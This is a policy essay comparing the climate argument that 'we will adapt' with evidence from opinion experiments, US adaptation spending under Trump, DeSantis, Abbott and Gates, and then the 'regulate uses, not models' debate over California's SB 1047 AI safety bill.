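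The results varied with how worried people had been about climate change beforehand. Among those who had not been very worried, people who read about adaptation supported mitigation policies more than people who read about mitigation. Among the most worried, the pattern tended to reverse. The researchers described these differences as relatively weak. Nobody in the survey read a neutral text, so the results don't show whether the adaptation text raised support among less worried people or the mitigation text lowered it. The second explanation is plausible, since the mitigation text called for changes that many of them probably disliked.

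### The Norwegian farmers

In the most detailed experiment, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025, *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*) recruited 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers in early 2023. They randomly assigned the farmers to watch one of two animated videos, each about 90 seconds long, or no video. Both videos promoted cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One explained that cover crops could help limit climate change. The other explained that farms were vulnerable to climate change and that cover crops would make them more resilient.

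The farmers then rated their support for a national agreement to cut emissions from agriculture and store more carbon in soil. They had answered a similar question before watching the videos. Later, the researchers checked government records to see which of them had applied for a cover-crop subsidy that year.

| | No video | Mitigation video | Adaptation video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support before (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
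| Average support after (1 to 7) | 4.47 | 4.80 | 4.92 |
| In favour after (5 or higher) | 54% | 66% | 75% |
| Applied for the subsidy | 15.4% | 16.8% | 15.6% |

Farmers who watched the adaptation video supported the agreement more than farmers who watched no video, by 0.45 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Byfuglien and her co-authors concluded that farmers do not treat adaptation as a substitute for mitigation. The video also increased concern about the local effects of climate change, as risk salience predicts.

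But much of that gap existed before the farmers watched the videos. Those assigned to the adaptation video started about 0.3 points more supportive than those assigned to no video. Random assignment often produces such differences, and this one was not statistically significant, but the comparison of final scores does not subtract it. Compared with each group's starting score, support rose by about 0.1 points after the adaptation video and 0.2 after the mitigation video. These figures are rough because the starting scores are rounded and some farmers skipped one of the questions. Even so, they make the experiment much better evidence against risk compensation than for risk salience.

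Most of the farmers whose views changed already leaned towards the agreement. When the researchers excluded its strongest supporters, the adaptation video's effect shrank to 0.10 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither video changed how many farmers applied for the subsidy. Almost half said they intended to apply, but only about 16% did, with almost no difference between the groups. The subsidy's conditions, such as not tilling the land before March, may have put many of them off.

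Cover crops are also an unusually easy case because they both protect a farm and store carbon, so a farmer who likes them doesn't have to choose between adaptation and mitigation. A sea wall, by contrast, protects a city without cutting its emissions.

Urban and colleagues tested the hypotheses more widely in 2021, in five experiments with about 4,800 people in four countries, and found no sign of risk compensation. According to Byfuglien and colleagues, thinking about adaptation first improved people's attitudes to mitigation in two of the five experiments and had no clear effect in the other three. Thinking about mitigation first did not change attitudes to adaptation.

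Byfuglien and her co-authors overstate the irrigation study's findings when they say that the adaptation article increased public support for mitigation and adaptation policies. They leave out that the result applied to moderates and that the second experiment did not replicate it. Readers who know the earlier work only from such summaries could easily think risk salience is better established than it is.

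### What makes people more supportive

If risk salience explains these results, descriptions of the damage from climate change should increase support for climate policy even when they don't mention adaptation. The economist Stantcheva and her co-authors surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them educational videos. Videos that only described the effects of climate change did not increase support for climate policies, but videos that explained how the policies work did.

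Telling people what adaptation would cost may affect their support for prevention more than telling them that adaptation is possible. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, gave 2,000 Americans a made-up newspaper article about a proposed gasoline tax. Some read only that a failure to cut emissions could be catastrophic, while others read what adapting might cost. The cost information slightly increased support for the tax, and more specific figures had a larger effect.

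That is a sensible response, because the more adaptation costs, the more it is worth paying to avoid needing it. By the same reasoning, people who hear that adaptation will be cheap should become less willing to pay a gasoline tax. The experiment did not include an article with that message, which is roughly what Goklany and Tillerson argued.

### A doubtful report of risk compensation

In *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, Jia, Tian and Liu (2021) report that risk compensation did occur in three experiments with 1,500 Chinese university students. In the first, 600 students answered questions about climate risk before and after reading articles about new technology. Their concern fell on average, which the researchers took as a sign that the technology had reassured the students.

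However, concern also fell among students whose articles did not mention climate change. It fell by an average of 2.42 points in that group, 2.79 among those who read that the technology would limit climate change, and 2.23 among those who read that it would help people adapt. These differences were not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the adaptation articles made concern fall further. The fall might have had an unrelated cause, such as students answering the same questions twice in one sitting.

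The published tables have a more serious problem. The third experiment used different students and measured how much money their choices took away from a tree-planting charity. Each of its six group averages is exactly 5.5 higher than the corresponding average for feeling reassured in the first experiment. Different people answering different questions would hardly ever produce such a match, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. Until somebody explains the match, the study should be given very little weight.

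### When people have to choose

Most of these studies let participants support as much adaptation and mitigation as they liked, and people who favour one tend to favour the other. *Hand in Hand* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2015) found a strong association between support for the two in surveys of 616 and 309 Europeans. But governments have limited money and attention, so it also matters which one people choose when they have to choose.

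Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024), in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, had 2,182 people in Germany divide €10 between real projects for mitigation and for adaptation in Germany. Some first read about near-term climate risks to Germany, and others about long-term risks to the whole world. A stronger sense of near-term national risk led people to give a larger share to adaptation, especially those who accepted that humans are the main cause of climate change. A stronger sense of long-term global risk led people to give more to mitigation. The shift toward adaptation came mainly from older participants, and the shift toward mitigation mainly from younger ones.

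This result complicates the idea that vivid accounts of the danger help mitigation. Someone who reads about floods in Germany may become more worried and want more of both policies, but still move money from mitigation to adaptation because adaptation will help sooner. If the budget is fixed, mitigation then loses money even though the reader hasn't become complacent, as risk compensation would require. Heckenhahn and his co-authors therefore question the common advice that campaigners should emphasise local, immediate damage.

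Americans' preferences between adaptation and mitigation differ by party. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2026), in *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation*, ran two experiments, the first with 1,516 Republicans. Some answered questions about adapting to extreme weather, while others answered the same questions with an added phrase attributing the weather to human-caused climate change. All then answered similar questions about mitigation. Republicans supported adaptation more than mitigation, especially when the questions mentioned only extreme weather. This was true of their beliefs and policy preferences, but not of what they said they would do themselves. In the second experiment, Democrats preferred mitigation, and the wording made no such difference to them.

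The experiments were not designed to show whether talk of adaptation lowers Republicans' support for mitigation. Everyone answered the adaptation questions first, so no group gave its views on mitigation without having seen them. Republicans may already have had a low opinion of mitigation. Bayes and her co-authors think emphasizing extreme weather could bring Republicans into a coalition for climate policy, but warn that it could also draw attention away from the longer-term problem. Many Republican voters already like to hear a Republican politician say "we will adapt."

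### How small an effect could the studies miss?

An experiment that finds no fall in support may have missed a small one. Suppose hearing about adaptation lowers support for emissions cuts by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the public is evenly divided, that would turn about 4 in 100 people from supporters into opponents, enough to decide a close referendum. A simple comparison of two groups of 400 people would detect an effect of that size only about three times in ten.

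Researchers can deal with this by deciding in advance how large an effect would matter, then testing whether the true effect is smaller than that. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran this kind of test on solar geoengineering with 2,284 Americans. They found no meaningfully large effect on donations to climate charities or support for a carbon tax, although other experiments on geoengineering have had mixed results.

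The adaptation experiments are more persuasive together than separately. If talk of adaptation greatly weakened support for prevention, several of them should have found that effect, but only one reports risk compensation, and it is unreliable. Talk of adaptation could still slightly weaken or slightly strengthen support.

### From "adaptation exists" to "adapt instead"

Participants in the experiments were mostly told that adaptation is possible or asked to think about it. No participants in the experiments described here were given the argument that we should adapt instead of pursuing prevention.

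The difference could easily reverse the result. Risk salience depends on a message that makes the danger vivid, as most of the adaptation messages did. The Norwegian video began with the vulnerability of farms, and the British participants all read about storms and floods. A message like Tillerson's reassures people about adaptation without making the danger vivid, so it is more likely to cause risk compensation than the messages in these experiments.

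The argument that we will adapt could also fail to weaken support for prevention. Earlier research in Britain found that people who accept human-caused climate change support adaptation policies, but not in place of mitigation, so they may reject an open proposal to replace one with the other.

The speaker probably matters too. Participants in these studies read short texts or mock news articles, or watched a video made by researchers. Voters hear "we will adapt" from party leaders and business executives, sometimes for years, and people often take their opinions on complicated policies from politicians they trust. But voters also hear opponents reply, and they can ignore a speech more easily than a text they are paid to read in a survey. So the effect outside an experiment could be larger or smaller.

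A better experiment would randomly assign people to read that adaptation is under way, that a country needs both adaptation and emissions cuts, or that it should adapt instead of cutting emissions. A fourth group would read something unrelated. Some readers of each message would see it attributed to a politician from their own party, and others to an unnamed writer. Everyone would then be asked whether they support a specific emissions law, immediately and a month later. If support fell only among people who read the third message, environmentalists would have no reason to avoid discussing adaptation, but good reason to answer the argument that it should replace emissions cuts.

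One experiment, with 6,816 people in twelve countries, tested the effect of hostile messages about climate in general. One group read 20 real tweets attacking climate science or climate policy, and another read none. The tweets made people feel less positive about action to limit climate change, by about a third of a standard deviation, and reduced the amount of work they did on a task that paid for tree planting. A single tweet had an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Six methods of preparing people for the tweets, including explaining the scientific consensus, gave almost no protection against the full set.

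So a message that attacks climate policy can lower support for it, at least for a few minutes. But this group read a mixture of claims, some of which denied basic science, so the experiment does not show what an argument for adaptation would have done by itself.

Evidence on arguments that accept climate science but favor delay comes mostly from surveys. Rhodes and Kulin wrote that research on the possible consequences of believing such arguments was lacking. In their own survey, described in DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial* (2026), the belief most closely linked to low support for climate policy was that other countries should act first. Only about a third of respondents held it. Most respondents expected new technology to play a central role in solving the problem, and those who did were more likely than others to support climate policy.

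The article sometimes treats these links as causes. For example, it claims that presenting climate policy as a threat to social justice "significantly reduced support", although the researchers only asked people what they believed. Its finding about technology is still useful here, because the argument for adapting instead of preventing also relies on optimism about what people can invent and build. Such optimism evidently need not make people oppose climate policy. But expecting better sea walls may not give someone a reason to want emissions cuts, the way expecting better solar panels does.

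These results are a poor guide to AI policy. A message about stronger cyber defences could reassure people that society will cope with dangerous AI models, or it could make them think about cyberattacks for the first time and want restrictions on the models. Many people have heard about climate change for decades and have firm views on it, while opinions on AI rules are probably less settled and so easier to move in either direction. An experiment on AI would need to distinguish the claim that society should build resilience from the claim that resilience makes restriction unnecessary.

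### Legislators are a different audience

All these experiments measure the opinions or behaviour of ordinary people, but legislators decide whether to pass a carbon tax. Legislators know more about the policy than most survey participants, hear from lobbyists on both sides, and have to think about donors and re-election.

An argument can also help block a law without changing anyone's mind about it. A senator who already opposes a carbon tax needs something to tell voters who are worried about floods. "We will adapt" sounds more responsible than "I don't want the tax", so voters may judge the senator less harshly for voting no. Researchers could test this by telling voters that a senator voted against the tax, giving only half of them the adaptation argument as the senator's reason, and comparing how harshly the two halves judge the senator.

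*State-level climate obstruction and discourses of climate delay* (2025) analyses transcripts of public hearings on two Arizona bills, from 2020 and 2022. Arguments for delaying climate action came particularly from electricity and gas companies' representatives and their allies, and most often stressed the harmful consequences of climate policy. The transcripts show which arguments legislators heard, but not whether any legislator would have voted differently without hearing them. Even an experiment that included all 90 Arizona state legislators could reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

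## Whether those who say "adapt" pay for adaptation

A senator who tells worried voters "we will adapt" will sooner or later have to vote on money for flood defences. That vote is better evidence of what the senator believes than the speech, because money is at stake. A country that lets emissions rise needs more sea walls and storm drains than it otherwise would, so people who sincerely want adaptation to replace emissions cuts should want them built. Oil companies passed an easy version of this test when they raised their own platforms, whereas politicians and philanthropists have to decide whether to protect other people. A later test is whether AI companies pay for the resilience they recommend.

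### The disaster grants that Trump signed into law and then cancelled

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs a programme called Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which pays state, local and tribal governments for construction that will reduce the damage from future disasters. FEMA calls this work "hazard mitigation", but in climate policy it counts as adaptation. E&E News' *Judge faults Trump admin for scrapping FEMA program* describes BRIC as the country's largest disaster preparedness programme and reports that Congress created it in 2018 and Donald Trump signed it into law.

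In April 2025, during Trump's second term, FEMA announced the end of BRIC. A group of mostly Democratic-led states sued in July. Carrier Management (2025) reports that in August a federal judge, Richard Stearns, barred the government from spending about $4 billion of BRIC money on other purposes, because otherwise it would "be lost forever". In December he ruled that the cancellation was unlawful. According to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*, FEMA had also broken the law by moving BRIC money into disaster relief and by refusing to provide a minimum sum for prevention each year.

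The states went back to court in February 2026, saying that FEMA had given no sign of complying. In March, Stearns (*Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order*, 2026) credited the agency with keeping the money in its disaster-prevention account, but found that it had not carried out several parts of his ruling. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that he accepted some of the reasons for the delay, including layoffs, a budget freeze and a new secretary at the department that oversees FEMA. Later that month, FEMA offered up to $1 billion under the programme it had once called wasteful, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA to Offer $1 Billion for Disaster Resilience After Lawsuit* (2026).

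The projects did not necessarily recover when the money was restored. According to the December ruling, the attempted closure had driven away other funders, and *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes communities scrambling to scale back works they had planned for years. Federal spending did continue, however. *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in November 2026 FEMA offered $400 million for reducing floods and awarded nearly $900 million in recovery and prevention grants.

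Money that a judge forces an agency to offer is not evidence that its leaders believe in adaptation. The original cancellation is better evidence of their views, but the administration gave its own reasons for it, including waste. BRIC did have faults, since projects were slow to start and small towns struggled with the applications. But the best-known American study, by the National Institute of Building Sciences, found that earlier federal grants for disaster-proofing had saved about $6 for every dollar spent. That average doesn't prove every BRIC project was worthwhile, but it is a reason to fix the programme rather than close it.

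The administration also wanted states to take more responsibility for disasters. This is a respectable position, because a state that expects Washington to pay for its levees has less reason to stop people building on flood plains. But the promise of relief also encourages people to build in dangerous places, so a consistent policy would cut relief at least as readily as prevention. Instead, FEMA moved prevention money into relief. Newswav's *Federal judge orders FEMA to restore billions in canceled disaster mitigation funding* reports that Trump had also approved no requests since February 2025 for the prevention money that states usually receive after a disaster.

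Some Republicans disagreed with him. Bill Cassidy, a senator from Louisiana, said on the Senate floor that BRIC "saves taxpayer dollars in the long-run". His record shows that a politician can oppose a major climate law and still fund adaptation. In 2021 he helped negotiate and voted for an infrastructure law that gave BRIC $1 billion, and in 2022 he voted against the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest package of clean-energy subsidies in American history.

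### Adaptation in the repeal of the endangerment finding

Trump calls climate change a hoax, so his budgets can't show whether he sincerely thinks people will adapt to it. They are better evidence of whether his officials are sincere, since some of them cited adaptation when arguing against regulating emissions.

The argument was about the endangerment finding, a 2009 decision by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding obliged the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles. *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026) explains that it later supported rules for power plants, aircraft and oil wells. EPA left adaptation out of its 2009 assessment because, although it accepted that people would adapt to some extent, it thought their responses depended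 too much on politics and personal choices to predict.

When EPA (2025) proposed to repeal the finding that August, it treated this omission as a serious fault. It argued that newer data on extreme weather, together with the decision to ignore adaptation and other emissions cuts, "fatally undermines" the finding's conclusions about such weather. It also questioned whether anyone could reasonably assess sea-level rise without considering adaptation, pointing to the infrastructure and planning decisions coastal governments and private owners had made since 2009.

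EPA was right that a forecast overstates the damage if it assumes nobody will respond to rising water. But adaptation costs money, and that cost is part of the harm. If a factory contaminates a town's wells, the residents can buy bottled water, but a regulator would not conclude that the factory was harmless. A fair estimate would subtract the damage that adaptation prevents and add what adaptation costs. In these passages EPA did neither. It used the omission of adaptation from forecasts to cast doubt on the danger, without claiming that adaptation would be enough or proposing any adaptation itself.

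The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 1 August 2025, four days before Stearns's first order on BRIC. EPA was citing local infrastructure as a reason to doubt the danger of climate change while FEMA was defending its cancellation of grants for local infrastructure. Different officials ran the two agencies, so the contradiction does not prove that either was insincere. Lee Zeldin, who led EPA, had pressed for federal spending on storm protection as a congressman from Long Island.

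But EPA, which criticised its predecessors for ignoring adaptation, had just withdrawn money for that too. In May 2025 it cancelled a $20 million grant to protect Kipnuk, a village in Alaska, from flooding and erosion. That October the remains of a typhoon wrecked much of the village. The cancellation probably didn't cause most of the damage, because builders could not have finished the work in time.

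### What remained in the final rule

The final rule, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (February 2026), relies much less on adaptation. The agency dropped the scientific rationale and argued mainly that it had no legal authority. It read the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, such as smog, and said that Congress had never clearly authorised it to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. It also argued that regulation would be futile, because even eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would barely affect global temperature or sea level.

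EPA still faulted the 2009 finding on procedural grounds for treating adaptation as out of scope, and said the agency should have considered it, along with costs, before triggering a duty to regulate. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a Harvard legal analysis, connects this complaint to EPA's new view that it must decide whether a danger exists and what to do about it in a single step. If courts accept that view, a future administration would have to discuss adaptation before it could regulate. But the rule does not find that Americans will adapt successfully, and EPA said it could not settle the scientific disputes in this rulemaking.

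EPA relies more on the futility argument, which resembles the German party's complaint about the tiny effect of Germany's emissions goal. In the proposal, EPA had supported a similar claim with a 2016 paper by Bjørn Lomborg and put American vehicles' share of global emissions at about 2.5%. McNamara (2026), in *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal*, objects that EPA cannot call the effect trivial while declining to engage with climate science. Her organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, is suing over the repeal, but this criticism seems right. A change can be too small to detect in measurements and still harm many people. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a related argument, observing that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems rather than solve them all at once.

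Trump and Zeldin also defended the repeal by saying it would save over $1.3 trillion. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, found that EPA's main analysis also projects almost $1.5 trillion in extra costs through 2055, mostly for fuel, repairs and insurance, without counting any harm to health or the climate. EPA found net savings under other assumptions, including lower fuel prices, so officials could sincerely have expected the repeal to save money, but they could hardly have expected it to reduce the need for adaptation. Tandon and colleagues cite an estimate that American emissions in 2035 would be 26–35% below their 2005 level without federal climate rules, compared with 32–44% with them.

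### Two governors who paid

Some opponents of emissions cuts do pay for adaptation, and the best evidence comes from Florida and Texas. In 2021 Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, signed a law creating the Resilient Florida grant programme, which has since committed more than $1 billion to flood defences, drainage and similar works. That December he proposed over $270 million for 76 projects. Asked about global warming at the event where he announced the proposal, he said that people who talk about it typically use it as a pretext for left-wing policies.

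His record on emissions matches that answer. In 2024 he signed a law that removed most mentions of climate change from Florida's statutes and banned offshore wind turbines. Yet the state still plans for sea-level rise, and the 2021 law requires local planners who use state money to work from federal projections of it.

Greg Abbott has followed a similar course in Texas. As the state's attorney general in 2010, he challenged the endangerment finding in court and lost. In 2018, the year after Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston, a reporter asked Abbott, by then governor, whether climate change was making such disasters worse. He said he was not a scientist and could not answer. Six months later he signed laws that put $793 million into a new fund for flood projects and provided more money for repairs and for matching federal grants.

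Both men spent large sums on protection they could have neglected, but neither has spent enough to show that a state can do without emissions cuts. Texas's first statewide flood plan, adopted in 2024, recommended projects estimated to cost about $54.5 billion, roughly 70 times the fund's original size.

The governors' reasons for spending on adaptation may also have little to do with the argument that it can replace prevention. A sea wall mainly protects local voters, while emissions cuts mainly help people elsewhere, so a governor who cared only about re-election would build the wall and ignore emissions, whatever he believed about the climate. The spending shows that DeSantis and Abbott expect more floods, but not that they have compared the cost of living with floods to the cost of preventing some of them. Both have avoided making that comparison in public.

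State adaptation also depends on federal money. Resilient Florida got much of its early funding from federal pandemic relief, and Texas expects Washington to pay about two thirds of the cost of a storm barrier near Galveston. DeSantis has not always supported such help for others. As a new congressman in 2013, he voted against letting the federal flood insurance programme borrow $9.7 billion to pay claims after Hurricane Sandy. He said the bill did not offset the cost with cuts elsewhere. He was objecting to federal debt rather than to adaptation, but his later requests for hurricane aid make the objection look less principled.

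### Bill Gates's memo

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has paid for both adaptation and emissions cuts. In his memo *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, published in October 2025 shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil, he argued that climate change will have serious consequences, especially for the poorest, but will not end civilisation. He wanted governments to judge climate policy less by temperature and more by how much it improves people's lives, and he called health and prosperity the best defence against climate change. Thomas Schelling had made nearly the same claim about developing countries as a member of the Copenhagen panel.

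Gates wrote his memo after rich countries had cut their aid budgets. Like Lomborg, he argued that shrinking aid money should go where it does the most good, which often means vaccines or better seeds. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who had criticised the Copenhagen rankings for assuming a small fixed budget, called the memo vague and confusing. Other critics objected that Gates had treated poverty and climate change as competing priorities when each makes the other worse.

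The memo supported prevention as well as adaptation. Gates wrote that every tenth of a degree of warming avoided is hugely beneficial, and asked for more innovation to make clean technology as cheap as the polluting kind. He had spent a decade investing in companies trying to do this, although his climate organisation, Breakthrough Energy, had dismissed much of its policy staff earlier that year.

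His foundation's spending is consistent with the memo. Within two weeks of the memo, the foundation announced $1.4 billion over four years to help small farmers in Africa and Asia cope with extreme weather, following a pledge of the same size in 2022. The new money comes to about $350 million a year, which is a lot for one donor but very little compared with the need. It equals a little over 1% of the international public finance that developing countries received for adaptation in 2024.

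Opponents of climate policy used the memo for their own purposes. Trump announced on social media that he had won the war on the climate change "hoax" and that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong. Gates replied that this badly misread what he had written. He almost certainly meant what he said and was paying for adaptation, but the memo gave Trump, who had cancelled BRIC, a talking point. The cancellation and the proposed repeal came months before the memo, so it did not cause them. It is harder to know whether it made later cuts easier to defend.

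### Private adaptation and public money

A person may sincerely say "we will adapt" and still vote against public funding for adaptation, such as BRIC. Homeowners can raise their houses, farmers can change crops, and families can move inland, all without a federal grant. Some free-market writers think public money makes matters worse, because subsidised sea walls and cheap flood insurance encourage people to build in places that will flood. The R Street Institute similarly objects to subsidies that discourage adaptation.

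Votes on flood insurance and bailouts would be a better test of politicians who say they favour private adaptation. They should be willing to let premiums rise to match the risk, even though this angers coastal voters, and to refuse a bailout after a storm. They should also want governments to publish accurate flood maps and weather forecasts, because private adaptation depends on information. And they should be willing to say that people will have to abandon some towns, since no homeowner can build a sea wall alone. A politician who opposes public defences, keeps insurance cheap and promises that every town will survive is probably not relying on private adaptation.

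Even then, a single vote is weak evidence. Large bills combine many subjects, and a legislator may reject one because of its taxes, its sponsor or party loyalty. New administrations often cancel programmes that their predecessors expanded, regardless of what the programmes do. A voting record over many years is better evidence, especially if it includes votes that were unpopular with the politician's own supporters. Such a record could be good evidence of sincerity, but not of whether adaptation will be adequate.

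## "Regulate uses, not models" in fights over AI laws

The closest equivalent to "we will adapt" in American AI policy is the slogan "regulate uses, not models". Its supporters want use-based rules, which target what somebody does with an AI system, such as defrauding a pensioner. They oppose model-based rules, which put duties on the companies that train or release AI models, such as testing a model before release. California's legislators faced this choice when they debated Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, and politicians in New York and Washington have argued about it since.

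### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters rather than everyday harms. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. A single high-end AI chip, performing a million billion operations a second, would need about 3,200 years for that much arithmetic. The bill also covered models made by training a covered model further, if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

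Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan with tests for dangerous abilities. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. An independent auditor had to check compliance every year, and developers had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

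If a violation harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to them, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those penalties are small compared with the damage from a $500 million cyberattack, but the state could also sue for damages. The ban on risky releases would also have applied before anybody was hurt.

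Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that size is a poor guide to danger, because a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, since it would apply strict standards to large models even for the most basic tasks and took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

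His point about size has some merit. A state agency could have changed the number of operations starting in 2027, but the $100 million condition would have stayed, so the law would still not have covered models that cost less, however dangerous they became. That is a reason to add a rule for dangerous small models, but a weak reason to leave large ones unregulated.

The complaint about context is a mild version of the use-based argument. But Newsom still wanted California to act before harm occurred, rather than wait and punish it afterward. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols and proactive guardrails. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, still called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble".

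### The case for regulating uses

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and spends heavily on elections, opposed SB 1047. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, later set out the firm's general argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). He pointed out that no single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is still liable. Similarly, the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. He argued that governments should concentrate on enforcing fraud and civil-rights laws, because they contain no exception for AI, and that model-based rules burden start-ups that can't afford dozens of lawyers.

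This history is selective, because governments do regulate how manufacturers make aircraft, cars and medicines, and they test many of these products before they go on sale. The history of hammers can't settle the more useful question of whether a powerful AI model is more like a hammer or a medicine. The worry about start-ups is also a weak objection to SB 1047 in particular, since few start-ups spend $100 million on training one model.

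In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a 2024 newsletter, the computer scientist and AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into blenders, dialysis machines or guided bombs. Ng argued that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would either close or make motors too small to be useful. The world would then lose some bombs, but also its blenders and dialysis machines. He therefore wanted regulators to judge the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves.

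This is a good argument against holding developers liable for every misuse. But Ng was criticising an earlier draft, and the final bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a short list of disasters. His comparison also assumes that a model adds as little to an attack as a motor adds to a bomb. Someone who buys a motor still has to learn how to build the bomb, whereas a capable enough model might supply much of that expertise. Governments control explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone misuses them, though they don't license the sale of ordinary motors.

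Ng took the principle behind his comparison from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who later developed a broader case for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology". In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that people usually can't tell whether a model is safe without knowing how and where someone will use it. Their clearest example is a phishing email, which may just remind an employee of a deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email does not have access to. To stop a model from writing such emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary work emails too. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses are a better defence, and they also work against phishing emails written by people.

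Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. They think a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, for example, because that material is harmful however it is used. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also write that testing and training models for safety is not useless. Legislators still have the hard task of working out where each kind of harm is easiest to stop.

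### A biased lender and a distant attacker

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage, and it rejects black applicants more often than equally creditworthy white ones. A use-based rule works well here. Regulators know who the bank is, it keeps records of its decisions, and it has money to compensate the people it turned away. The developer might have found nothing wrong with the model, because the bias could come from the bank's data or from the way its staff use the results.

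American law already prohibits discrimination in lending, but it can be hard to prove when a computer makes the decision. Colorado's SB 205, passed in May 2024, addresses this kind of case. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, SB 205 deals with the risk to consumers from algorithmic discrimination, whereas SB 1047 dealt with critical harms to public safety. Foley, another law firm, says Colorado regulates AI according to the business or application it is used in, while SB 1047 would have regulated it according to the model's complexity.

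If someone abroad uses a model to attack hospital computers, a new rule against that use would add little, because the attack is already a crime. The police may never identify the attacker, and his government may refuse to hand him over. Even if he came to court, he could not repay the damage. An attacker who owns $50,000 and does $500 million of damage can repay one ten-thousandth of it. A biological attack is worse still, because a court can't reverse the spread of a virus the way it can make a bank reconsider a mortgage.

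Simon Last and Paul Lekas argued about SB 1047 in a pair of opinion pieces for the Los Angeles Times. Last, who co-founded the software company Notion, wrote that cyberattacks and the use of bioweapons were already illegal, and that the bill added the missing means of preventing them. Lekas, who heads public policy for a software trade association, thought the bill would force developers to foresee every possible misuse. He compared this to halting production of a medicine because someone overdosed. The comparison partly works against him, since regulators require companies to test medicines before selling them. But he was right that there were no generally accepted standards for measuring a model's risk, so a developer could not be sure what a court would consider reasonable care.

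Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that safeguards in the model would do much to stop bioterrorists either. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the difficult part of an attack is obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. Most questions an attacker would ask are about general biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to honest biologists.

SB 1047 answered part of this objection by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The rest of the objection depends on how much a model helps with the difficult steps, which changes as models improve. Developers can also refuse only the most dangerous questions about biology and give fuller access to researchers whose identity they have checked. Some defences outside the model are promising too. For instance, companies that sell custom DNA can check orders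 for dangerous sequences, which would catch some attackers even if they were using a stolen model. These checks are cheap enough to be worth having alongside safeguards in the model, but they can't replace those safeguards because some suppliers may not carry them out.

### What happens to open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download and modify the models. The journalist Timothy Lee considers these open models the main difficulty with SB 1047. In Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), he notes that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The bill would have made the original developer responsible for many of these modified versions. Lee thought the bill came close to banning large open models, because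 Meta's lawyers might have advised against releasing any.

The bill's supporters disagreed. According to Safe Secure AI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a developer could release any covered model openly after running safety tests and reaching a reasonable judgement about the results. The duty to shut a model down also applied only to copies the developer controlled. So a developer could have released a model that couldn't do great harm even with its safeguards removed. If a model could competently help the public make bioweapons once its safeguards were removed, it is hard to see why the developer should publish its weights, which can't be recalled. The burden would have come from the cases in between, where the tests were inconclusive and a cautious lawyer would advise against release. Much of it would have fallen on researchers and small companies that rely on free models.

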